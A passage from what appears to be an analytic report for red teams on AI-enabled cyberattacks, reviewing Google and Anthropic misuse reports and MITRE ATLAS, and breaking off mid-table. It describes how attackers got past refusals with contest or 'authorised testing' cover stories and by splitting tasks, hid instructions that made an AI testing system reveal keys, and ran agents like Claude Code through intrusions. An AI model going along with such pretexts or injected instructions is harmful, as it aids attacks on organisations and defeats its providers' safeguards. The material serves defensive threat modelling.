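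Rodriguez and colleagues also picked the 13 cases for their exceptional impact, and the survey's standard attacker, a typical Google security expert, is far more skilled than most criminals. A less skilled attacker might find exploitation much harder relative to the other stages. Using a standard attacker does make the estimates comparable, and asking for ranges and a second opinion was sensible, but these are still the judgements of ten people at one company. They seem reliable enough to support testing weaponization before installation, but they don't support fine distinctions, such as treating exploitation at 9.8% as less important than a stage just over 10%.

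### Testing Gemini

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed several measures of an attack's cost. Testers can record how long the model takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. These measures interact, so even an unreliable model can save an attacker money if each attempt is cheap enough. For example, if an attempt costs $2 and works one time in ten, each success costs $20 on average.

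The paper gives no formula for the final score, but a price index built on the same idea would look like this:

$$I = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{\sum_s c'_{ks}}{\sum_s c_{ks}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of attack chain $k$, the weights sum to 1, and $c_{ks}$ and $c'_{ks}$ are the costs of its stage $s$ without and with AI. If $I$ is 0.8, AI has made the basket 20% cheaper. For an attack with the average cost shares in the table, halving the cost of weaponization would make the whole attack 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Any such score therefore depends heavily on the experts' estimates and on the weights given to different kinds of attack. The benchmark also weights individual techniques by how common they are in real attacks.

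Rodriguez and colleagues tested the model on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player hacks a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. The company Pattern Labs supplied the challenges from an unpublished collection, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. The model got a goal, a description of the system and 30 turns, with one command per turn.

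Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate. Its success rate was 30% at malware development, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mostly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough capabilities.

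The scores for information gathering and malware development are both relevant to phishing. But the challenges involved exploiting software, evading detection and attacking simulated networks, none of which requires the model to fool a person. The phishing chain therefore reached the last stage of the framework without a test of whether AI writes better phishing emails. The published results are success rates and a chart of potential savings, so they don't show how much time or money the model would have saved anyone.

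The score of 11 out of 50 is now mainly of historical interest. Exploitation was the model's weakest skill in March 2025, but 20 months later Google reported that an attacker's AI agent was writing exploits and launching them on its own.

### How the basket aged

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its first report on the misuse of Gemini in January 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues used it to build the basket. The five updates since then can be used to test their choices. All are titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, and they came out in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. The September update is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*.

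| Development | Google's report | Nearest chain in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers tell a model that they are in a capture-the-flag contest | November 2025 | None |
| Malware calls a language model while it runs | November 2025 | Malware |
| More attempts to copy a model by querying it | February 2026 | None |
| Attackers pool accounts to get cheap, anonymous access | May 2026 | None |
| Criminals hold a zero-day exploit that AI apparently helped develop | May 2026 | Zero-day |
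| Attackers compromise software that connects AI models | May 2026 | Malware, in part |
| An agent turns security patches into exploits | November 2026 | Zero-day, in part |

The zero-day exploit is the clearest success for the basket. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular system administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password. Criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found it first and may have prevented this. Google didn't think Gemini was involved but had high confidence that some model was, because the script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

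Rodriguez and colleagues had listed finding unknown flaws, or zero-days, as a bottleneck that AI could relieve. But they associated zero-days with advanced attackers and suggested techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. The flaw in this case was a logic error, an exception the developer had coded that contradicted the login rules. Google's analysts think language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while fuzzing tends to find crashes.

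### Agents that attack without supervision

According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's analysts wrote in September 2026 that they had seen an attacker use a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. They had not yet seen fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets.

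The statement about autonomous pipelines went out of date in ten weeks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in November Google described exploit_agent, a system its analysts had found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. A comment in one of its files called it a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests that some attacks had succeeded but doesn't prove that the agent carried out each theft without help.

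A patched flaw is no longer a zero-day, so the basket only partly covers this attack. Exploiting a patched flaw may also be easier for a model. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that an attacker studying a patch can concentrate on a few sources, such as the two versions of the code and the release notes, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search. The victims are organisations that haven't installed the patch yet. Google also counted an average of 11 zero-day exploits a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, and then 22 in August. Those counts include exploits that people wrote without AI, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

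The judgement that AI mainly adds speed and scale has held up well. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and in greater numbers.

The benchmark's scores for individual skills were a poorer guide to real attacks. Gemini had done best at avoiding detection and worst at exploitation, yet the attack agents of late 2026 find and exploit simple flaws but are fairly easy to spot. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". This may be because an evasion puzzle tests a single careful action, whereas an agent attacking a real network generates a lot of traffic. AI has been more useful for disguising malware. LONGSTREAM, a program that Google linked to Russian attacks on Ukraine, was padded with harmless code, apparently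 written by a model, that checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

Several of the attack agents are open-source tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems. Help Net Security reports that the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August 2026 against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes another attacker who customised PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. Because the tools are open source, a red team can run the same software as the attackers and compare what different models add to it, which makes its job easier than usual.

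### Malware that calls a model

The malware chain included the possibility that AI would help malicious programs change their code and evade detection. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly described this as help with creating malware, but some programs now query a model after they have infected a device. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary by a member of Google's team, identifies PROMPTSTEAL, used by the Russian group APT28, as the first such program observed in live operations. A second, experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, tried to use Gemini to rewrite its own code.

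Google Threat Intelligence Group describes in detail a third, PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones. The malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini replies with an action and a position, and the malware taps or swipes there. The prompt gives Gemini a harmless role and presents the task as a calculation about screen geometry.

A red team that only imitates people typing into a chatbot would miss this misuse, because the requests come from a program and each one looks like a harmless question about where a button is. The company running the model can disable the account that the malware uses, but PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have prepared for that, because they can send infected phones a new access key.

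### What the basket left out

All seven chains begin with an attacker who already has a model that complies with their requests, and end with a victim outside the AI system. They therefore cover misusers but leave out most system attackers, as well as the work a misuser has to do to get the model to comply.

Attackers also have to get past refusals. By November 2025, they were posing as students in capture-the-flag contests, and Google also mentions people who claimed to be researchers. The contest pretext is awkward for developers because real students and professionals enter these contests, and Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini with the same kind of exercise. Their tests simply gave the model its goal, so they measured what it could do once it had agreed to help. A red team could test the pretext by telling a model that it is in a contest and then adding signs that the target is a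 real company.

The other part is paying for the model. Help Net Security quotes Google's analysts as calling the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. This cost is effectively a bottleneck, but the survey couldn't have found it because the experts estimated the cost of attacks without AI. The May report describes attackers getting around it with tools that open trial accounts automatically or combine many accounts behind a single connection. Others steal access. One attacker got an AI agent at METR, an AI research organisation, to reveal the key to its model account, and used the key for about three weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* puts the value of the credits used at about $600,000.

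Stolen access to language models is now sold on underground markets. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, sometimes for models with their safeguards removed. For a red team, this weakens the common assumption that a misuser has one account whose history the company can check. An attacker who spreads requests over dozens of stolen accounts may look like dozens of ordinary customers.

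Attacks on AI systems are missing, apart from some overlap with the malware chain. In February 2026, Google reported a rise in model extraction, also called distillation attacks, according to iAfrica. In these attacks, someone queries a model through its ordinary interface to reproduce how it works. Each query can be harmless, so testing for refusals won't reveal the attack. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many different models, and Google warned that this could expose its users' access keys. Later in the year, suspected North Korean attackers altered a settings file so that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, downloaded malware whenever its user started it.

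### Reweighting the basket

Rodriguez and colleagues always meant to update the basket, so these gaps don't discredit the framework. The additions are fairly clear: a chain for recently patched flaws, a stage for getting access to a model, and a separate basket for attacks on AI systems. Deciding how much weight each one deserves is harder.

Google's reports are a poor basis for exact weights because they concentrate on what is new. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers most commonly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. A basket weighted by headlines would have too many autonomous agents in it and too few routine requests, such as help with a broken script. The criteria of prevalence and severity also conflict here, and somebody has to decide how to trade them off.

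The records also cover some attackers better than others. Google's analysts found exploit_agent, and a similar system for managing more than 23,800 stolen keys and passwords, on servers that their operators had left exposed. More careful attackers may be running better systems that Google hasn't found. Google believes the developers of the zero-day exploit used another company's model, in which case Gemini's logs couldn't have revealed the exploit. Records from other companies, such as Anthropic's data on banned accounts, can fill part of that gap.

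The expert estimates need replacing too. Hultquist says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that we can now presume every attacker uses AI in some way, so the cost of an attack without it is no longer a realistic starting point. Google could repeat the survey with recent, more ordinary attacks and give its experts the tools that attackers have. If weaponization no longer made up about a third of the total cost, the tests should shift towards whichever stage had become the most expensive.

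## Anthropic: 832 banned accounts mapped to known attack techniques

Google's misuse reports describe striking cases but contain few counts, so a red team can't learn from them how often attackers ask for each kind of help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published counts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. It matches their activity to ATT&CK techniques and gives each account a risk score.

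### From banned accounts to 13,873 observations

Anthropic banned these accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the parts of its usage policy that deal with cyber activity. It found them through a combination of automated safeguards and human investigation. It also banned other accounts during the year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to show which techniques the attacker had used. They then worked in three steps:

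1. They summarised the activity on each account.
2. They picked out the tactics, techniques and procedures in each summary.
3. They matched these to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time.

The mapping produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. That is about 17 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account, so an observation seems to mean that a technique appeared in an account's summary, however many prompts the attacker used on it. Somebody who asked for malware once would count the same as somebody who spent months developing it. The counts measure how many attackers wanted each kind of help, but are a poor guide to how much help each attacker got.

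### A risk score that adds

The AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence links them to known groups or activity, and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, using the account's prompts and tool use.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm and how risky the interface is. The programming interface and Claude Code score highest, because attackers can use them to automate actions.
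- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences. The points come from safety classifiers, which are programs that label harmful activity, and from investigators' judgement.

Conventional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and they describe two cases that multiplication would score as zero. In one, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no malicious intent, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had helped make it. In the other, a criminal has built working malware, but nobody has found a victim yet.

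The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the two rules can disagree.

| Invented attacker | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware developer with no known victim | 30 | 30 | 1 | 61 | 900 |
| Clumsy intruder with one known victim | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 3,375 |

The malware developer ranks first when the components are added, but the intruder ranks first when they are multiplied, because a very low component reduces a product more sharply than a sum. The component doesn't have to be zero for this to happen, though an impact of zero would make the developer's product zero.

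Adding suits a company that wants to catch attackers before they do harm. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. To estimate expected damage, a red team would need to find the chance of success another way, such as by running the attack.

### Frequent requests and dangerous ones

Most attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% used it to disable or get around security tools. Far fewer used it for work inside a victim's network. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage staff accounts, were also fairly rare in the sample, although they are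 common in real intrusions.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique predicted risk nearly as well. Several related techniques were three to five times more common among the highest-risk attackers than in the whole sample. These included copying stored passwords from a compromised machine and planting a web shell, a script that gives an attacker a back door into a web server. Preparing tools, evading defences and sending targeted phishing emails were about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk attackers.

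The correlation between lateral movement and risk probably comes partly from how the score works. An attacker moving through a real network has usually done more damage than one still writing malware, and so gets more points for impact. Lateral movement is a useful warning sign, but its correlation with the score isn't independent evidence of danger.

The signs investigators traditionally rely on did much worse. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated with the risk score at only $r = 0.27$. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and skill then correlated with the rest of the score at $r = 0.28$. Squaring these correlations shows that each sign accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we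 learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The choice of interface made no detectable difference either, even though the score gives extra points for riskier interfaces. But 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, so a red team that tests only the chat window would miss how most of them worked.

Given these findings, a red team has to choose between testing what attackers ask for most and testing what the most dangerous attackers ask for. The table shows four ways it could divide 100 hours between malware development and lateral movement. The comparison is based on three assumptions: malware developers have the same average risk score as the whole sample, malware development is equally common at every level of risk, and lateral movement is four times as common among the highest-risk attackers.

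| Rule for dividing the time | Hours on malware development | Hours on lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts | 91 | 9 |
| Share of accounts × average risk score | 90 | 10 |
| Share of accounts × how much more common the technique is among the highest-risk attackers | 72 | 28 |
| Average risk score alone | 45 | 55 |

Multiplying each frequency by its average risk score hardly changes the plan, because the scores differ much less than the frequencies do. A team with a risk-weighted plan could still spend nearly all its time on common requests.

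The tests also differ in how much work they take. A red team can test malware development by automatically sending thousands of separate requests and counting refusals. To test lateral movement, it has to build a simulated network, leave credentials for the model to find, and let an agent run for a long time. A sensible compromise is to choose automated tests by how common each technique is among attackers, and to spend expert time on the rarer behaviour of high-risk attackers.

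That behaviour may not stay rare. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Use of Claude to discover accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. If the trend continues, Guru and colleagues expect these later-stage techniques to become so common that defenders could no longer use them to identify the most dangerous attackers.

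### GTG-1002 and the missing techniques

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for attackers who abuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the case public in November 2025. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the intrusion process. It also reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

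GTG-1002 looked ordinary in the ATT&CK data. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk attackers, and several low-risk attackers used more than 30. It differed in how it combined them. The group ran Claude Code on a computer set up for penetration testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. In one intrusion, the model exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal cloud systems. It collected keys and access tokens there and used them to move further in. It chose what to probe next without waiting for instructions, and it adapted when it encountered systems the operators hadn't anticipated. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data.

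A list of techniques can't capture this. Two attackers could use the same 30 techniques, one by typing each command over several weeks and the other by giving an agent a target and leaving it to work, and their ATT&CK profiles would be identical. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, decides where to go next, or acts without human intervention. Guru and colleagues report that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but their method made this almost inevitable, because it turned each summary into ATT&CK entries and couldn't count behaviour that had no entry.

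They propose adding new categories to ATT&CK that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, objects that MITRE should instead develop ATLAS, its existing framework for AI. ATT&CK seems a better fit because GTG-1002 attacked ordinary organisations, while ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. Meanwhile, a red team can add the missing information to its own threat models by recording who chooses each step, how many steps the agent takes between human decisions, and which decisions the attacker keeps.

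An earlier attacker, GTG-2002, had also used Claude Code to carry out intrusions, though GTG-1002 went further by letting it link the stages by itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-2002 as a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. The criminal put standing instructions in a file that Claude Code read during every session, including preferred attack methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. A red team could easily copy this set-up to test whether the model keeps acting on the cover story as evidence against it builds up, which a single deceptive prompt doesn't test.

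### What changed by September 2026

GTG-1002 was exceptional in the June study. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that its way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it overlaps with the study by a few months. Its cyber cases include:

- a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until they no longer did;
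- suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, one of whom extracted more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work;
- a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated search for software flaws produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month;
- a lone French-speaking activist who went after 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them.

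Some of these attackers built their own scaffolding, and others downloaded it. Several used PentAGI, the open-source tool that Google had also seen in attacks, or a tool derived from it. A red team therefore needs to include autonomous attacks in its threat models of a single person with a grudge and a free tool, as well as in those of governments.

The September report doesn't show how common such attackers are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The June study counted hundreds of accounts and the September report selected a few, so comparing them can show that a method has spread to new kinds of attacker but can't measure the rate.

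The September cases also show that the June study overemphasized autonomy. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, because autonomy makes an operation faster and cheaper but doesn't by itself determine how much damage it does. In several of the most serious attacks, a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as attackers have for years. ATT&CK therefore remains a good source for the individual steps of a test, even though it doesn't cover how an agent links them.

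GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, was both a misuser and a system attacker. It hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed, and got the system to reveal its keys to several providers' models. The group then used those keys to continue attacking that company and others. It tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to get access to one. A threat model for this group needs both roles, because each successful attack on an AI system enabled further misuse.

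### Harms outside hacking

Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that had broken Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, so a red team can't use their counts to assess other kinds of misuse. The September report also covers influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, the kind of model copying Google had reported too.

A list of hacking techniques is a poor guide to harms such as influence operations. Anthropic traced one operation to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Most attracted little attention.

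A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached a wider audience because a radio station broadcast the material every day. The operator also used Claude for employment contracts that required political loyalty and for scoring staff. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

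To imitate this operator, a red team would have to reproduce weeks of fairly ordinary editorial work and reword its requests after each refusal. Testing whether Claude will write propaganda would cover only a small part of the operation. The team would also need to consider how the output is distributed, since it would have a very different effect on national radio than on an unread website.

Distillation leaves yet another kind of trace. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude at their peak, through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accuses two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their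 own. If so, some people whose prompts appear in Anthropic's logs didn't know they were using Claude. An investigator who assumed that each account represented one person with one purpose would misunderstand both cases.

### How far to trust the counts

The June study includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about to map their techniques. The second requirement probably favours people who used Claude heavily, since someone who asked two questions leaves little to summarise. The median of 16 techniques may therefore be too high for misusers in general. Careful attackers could also be missing, because they reveal as little as possible.

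The study also treats each account as one attacker, so it may count someone with five accounts five times, and each account may show only part of that person's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to specialise in one task, such as configuring a private network or converting browser extensions. An analyst who scored those accounts separately would see several narrow projects instead of one broad operation.

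Another problem is that requests made with stolen keys appear under the victim's name. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, rotating among them to blend in with their owners' traffic.

These problems make the overall percentages uncertain, but the rise from 33% to 56% has a further weakness. Anthropic's detection changed during the year, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It is possible to work out how large that contribution would have to be. Let $q$ be the true share of attackers at medium risk or above. Let $d_H$ be the chance that one of them ends up in the study, and $d_L$ the same chance for a low-risk attacker. The share $s$ that appears in the study then satisfies

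$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{d_H}{d_L}.$$

The left-hand side was about 0.50 in the first half of the year and 1.28 in the second, using the unrounded shares of 33.5% and 56.1%. If the attackers hadn't changed at all, Anthropic's ability to catch and document higher-risk attackers relative to low-risk ones, $d_H/d_L$, would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.5. That is a large improvement for six months, though perhaps not impossible for a company building detectors aimed at those attackers. Better detection probably explains some of the rise but not all of it.

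Guru and colleagues cite the shift from phishing towards work inside networks as a sign that attackers really changed, but a detector designed to spot intrusions would produce the same shift. The score could also have risen because Claude improved. The score's vulnerability component measures how much the model can help, so an attacker who made the same request in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second. The risk would really have increased, but because of the model rather than the attackers.

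The next study will be even harder to compare with this one, because Anthropic has used these results to update its classifiers to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores. Those techniques should become more common among banned accounts even if attackers don't change what they do.

Anthropic also scored its own data. Its investigators and classifiers supplied much of the score, and Claude graded the attackers' skill. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (rank correlation 0.96). This is good evidence that Claude's judgement of skill didn't drive the results, but it doesn't test the judgements of impact or of the model's contribution. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, Maier (2026) similarly notes the limits of what anyone can learn from threat intelligence that a company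 generates about itself. A stronger check would be for outside investigators to score a sample of the accounts without seeing Anthropic's scores.

These problems affect some findings more than others. Regardless of how the sample was selected, 54 banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, so a red team has good reason to test for it. But selection effects could easily change the 6.5% figure, so a team should not treat it as the share of all attackers who want such help.

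### Attackers who use several models

Even perfect logs from one company would leave out what attackers do with other companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI also recognised the actor behind an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, because OpenAI had disrupted the same actor a year earlier. It could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

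Attackers can also divide a task so that no single request looks harmful. ChatGPT refused when a Russian-speaking malware developer asked directly for malicious code, so the developer asked for components instead, such as code to read data stored by a browser. OpenAI thinks the developer probably assembled the components elsewhere, but it couldn't check.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest example of what one provider misses. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators found posts on several websites with a hashtag from the report,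 though hardly anyone had engaged with them.

The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, models that people can run on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm those experiments, and it isn't known which model, if any, helped with the Takaichi campaign. If the user hadn't come back to have the report edited, OpenAI's records would have shown only a refused request.

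That refusal, which a red team would normally count as a success, kept the model from helping to plan the campaign but didn't stop the attacker. A more realistic test would give the red team a second, openly available model to use for any step the first one refused. The testers could then measure how much the first model still contributed through translation, editing and harmless-looking code, and how much time its refusals added.

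## MITRE ATLAS: a shared catalogue that grades its evidence

An attacker who uses several companies' models leaves only part of the evidence in each company's logs. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue draws on a wider range of sources, collecting attacks on AI systems that companies, researchers and victims have made public. It labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it.

### How MITRE builds the catalogue

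MITRE's *ATLAS Data* repository mainly holds tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. Tactics and techniques mean the same as in ATT&CK. A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques, and a case study breaks one attack into steps and matches them to techniques. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), each technique's page has also shown examples from those steps since late 2021, so a reader can see how somebody carried the technique out.

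In July 2026 ATLAS had 16 tactics, and 14 of them have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers every way of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to holding a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. The two catalogues now differ slightly in the tactics they share, because ATLAS still had a tactic called "Defense Evasion" in July, three months after MITRE split it in two in ATT&CK.

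*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new process through which outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The paper doesn't explain what a submitter has to prove before MITRE accepts a proposal. Through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sixteen organisations contributed to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. They include several banks, a healthcare company, Microsoft, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

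### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

MITRE added the evidence labels in September 2025. The table compares them with the three grades introduced earlier.

| Label | What it means | Earlier grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | Shown |
| Demonstrated | The technique was effective in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Shown |
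| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system | Seen in use |

ATLAS has no label for attacks that people have only imagined, so such attacks presumably don't belong in the catalogue. Splitting *shown* into two labels is useful because an attack that works on a laboratory model may fail against a product with filters and limited permissions.

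MITRE's (2026) data file for the July release includes a label for each technique. The next table counts the first 95 entries, up to number 53, "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The numbering runs to at least 115, and the table omits most of the newer techniques for attacking agents.

| Label | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 25 | 20 | 45 (47%) |
| Demonstrated | 13 | 23 | 36 (38%) |
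| Feasible | 3 | 11 | 14 (15%) |

Attackers have used nearly half of these entries, so a red team that tested only realized techniques would still have many to test. But the more specific entries have less evidence behind them, with 37% of sub-techniques realized compared with 61% of techniques. A technique counts as realized if attackers have used any version of it. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" is realized, but its three sub-techniques (collecting datasets, models or agent settings) are only demonstrated.

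Many of the realized entries also have little to do with AI. MITRE lists 13 of the 45 only under "Enterprise", meaning they apply to ordinary company systems. These include logging in with someone else's password and copying files from a computer.

The labels lend some support to the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients. ATLAS has five sub-techniques for crafting inputs that fool a predictive model, such as a malware detector. Only one of them, changing the input by hand, is labelled "realized". The other four are labelled "demonstrated", including both kinds of computed optimisation and the transfer of computed inputs from a stand-in model.

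Some labels look too low. MITRE labels "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" only *feasible*, although its own description cites frauds against real companies, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The definition of *realized* requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, and these frauds targeted people, which might explain the label. But ordinary phishing also targets people, and MITRE labels it *realized*. MITRE created the deepfake entry in April 2026 and may not have updated the label yet.

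In July 2026, ATLAS still graded indirect prompt injection as only "demonstrated". Two months later, Anthropic described GTG-50020, the criminal group that used hidden instructions to extract an AI company's keys. A red team should therefore read the evidence behind a low grade before dropping a technique from its plans.

### Faster releases, and AI in ATT&CK

ATLAS grew slowly at first. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies when ATLAS launched. By September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

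The September 2025 release also added 15 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on AI agents. These techniques include planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its settings, and using its own tools to send data out. The catalogue had 84 techniques by November, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, an unofficial guide from the security company Vectra AI.

MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the phase that ended in April 2026. Ten of the 95 entries counted above date from 2026, all of them sub-techniques. The newest, from 31 July, describes attackers who tamper with the prompt templates packaged inside a downloadable model file. The tampering can insert hidden instructions into every later conversation without changing the model itself.

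Another of the ten, "AI Service Proxies", covers services that resell access to commercial models, sometimes through stolen accounts. ATLAS added it in March 2026 and labels it realized. It fills a gap in Google's basket of attacks, which had no stage for getting access to a model.

ATT&CK changes less often. MITRE's *Version History* lists a major release every April and October in recent years. The April 2026 release mostly reorganised existing material, while the October release added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". There can't be many, because the part of ATT&CK covering company networks gained only nine techniques and sub-techniques in total between the two releases. MITRE's summary doesn't specify whether any of the new AI techniques covers an agent that chooses its own next step, which Anthropic had found missing.

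### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that acts on its user's computer without constant supervision. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and it went viral in late January 2026 (Beardslee, 2026, *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*). It could run any command on the computer, stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and accepted unvetted plug-ins. Security researchers soon began publishing ways to attack it.

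MITRE (2026) examined four of these attacks in its first rapid-response report.

| Date | Way in | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
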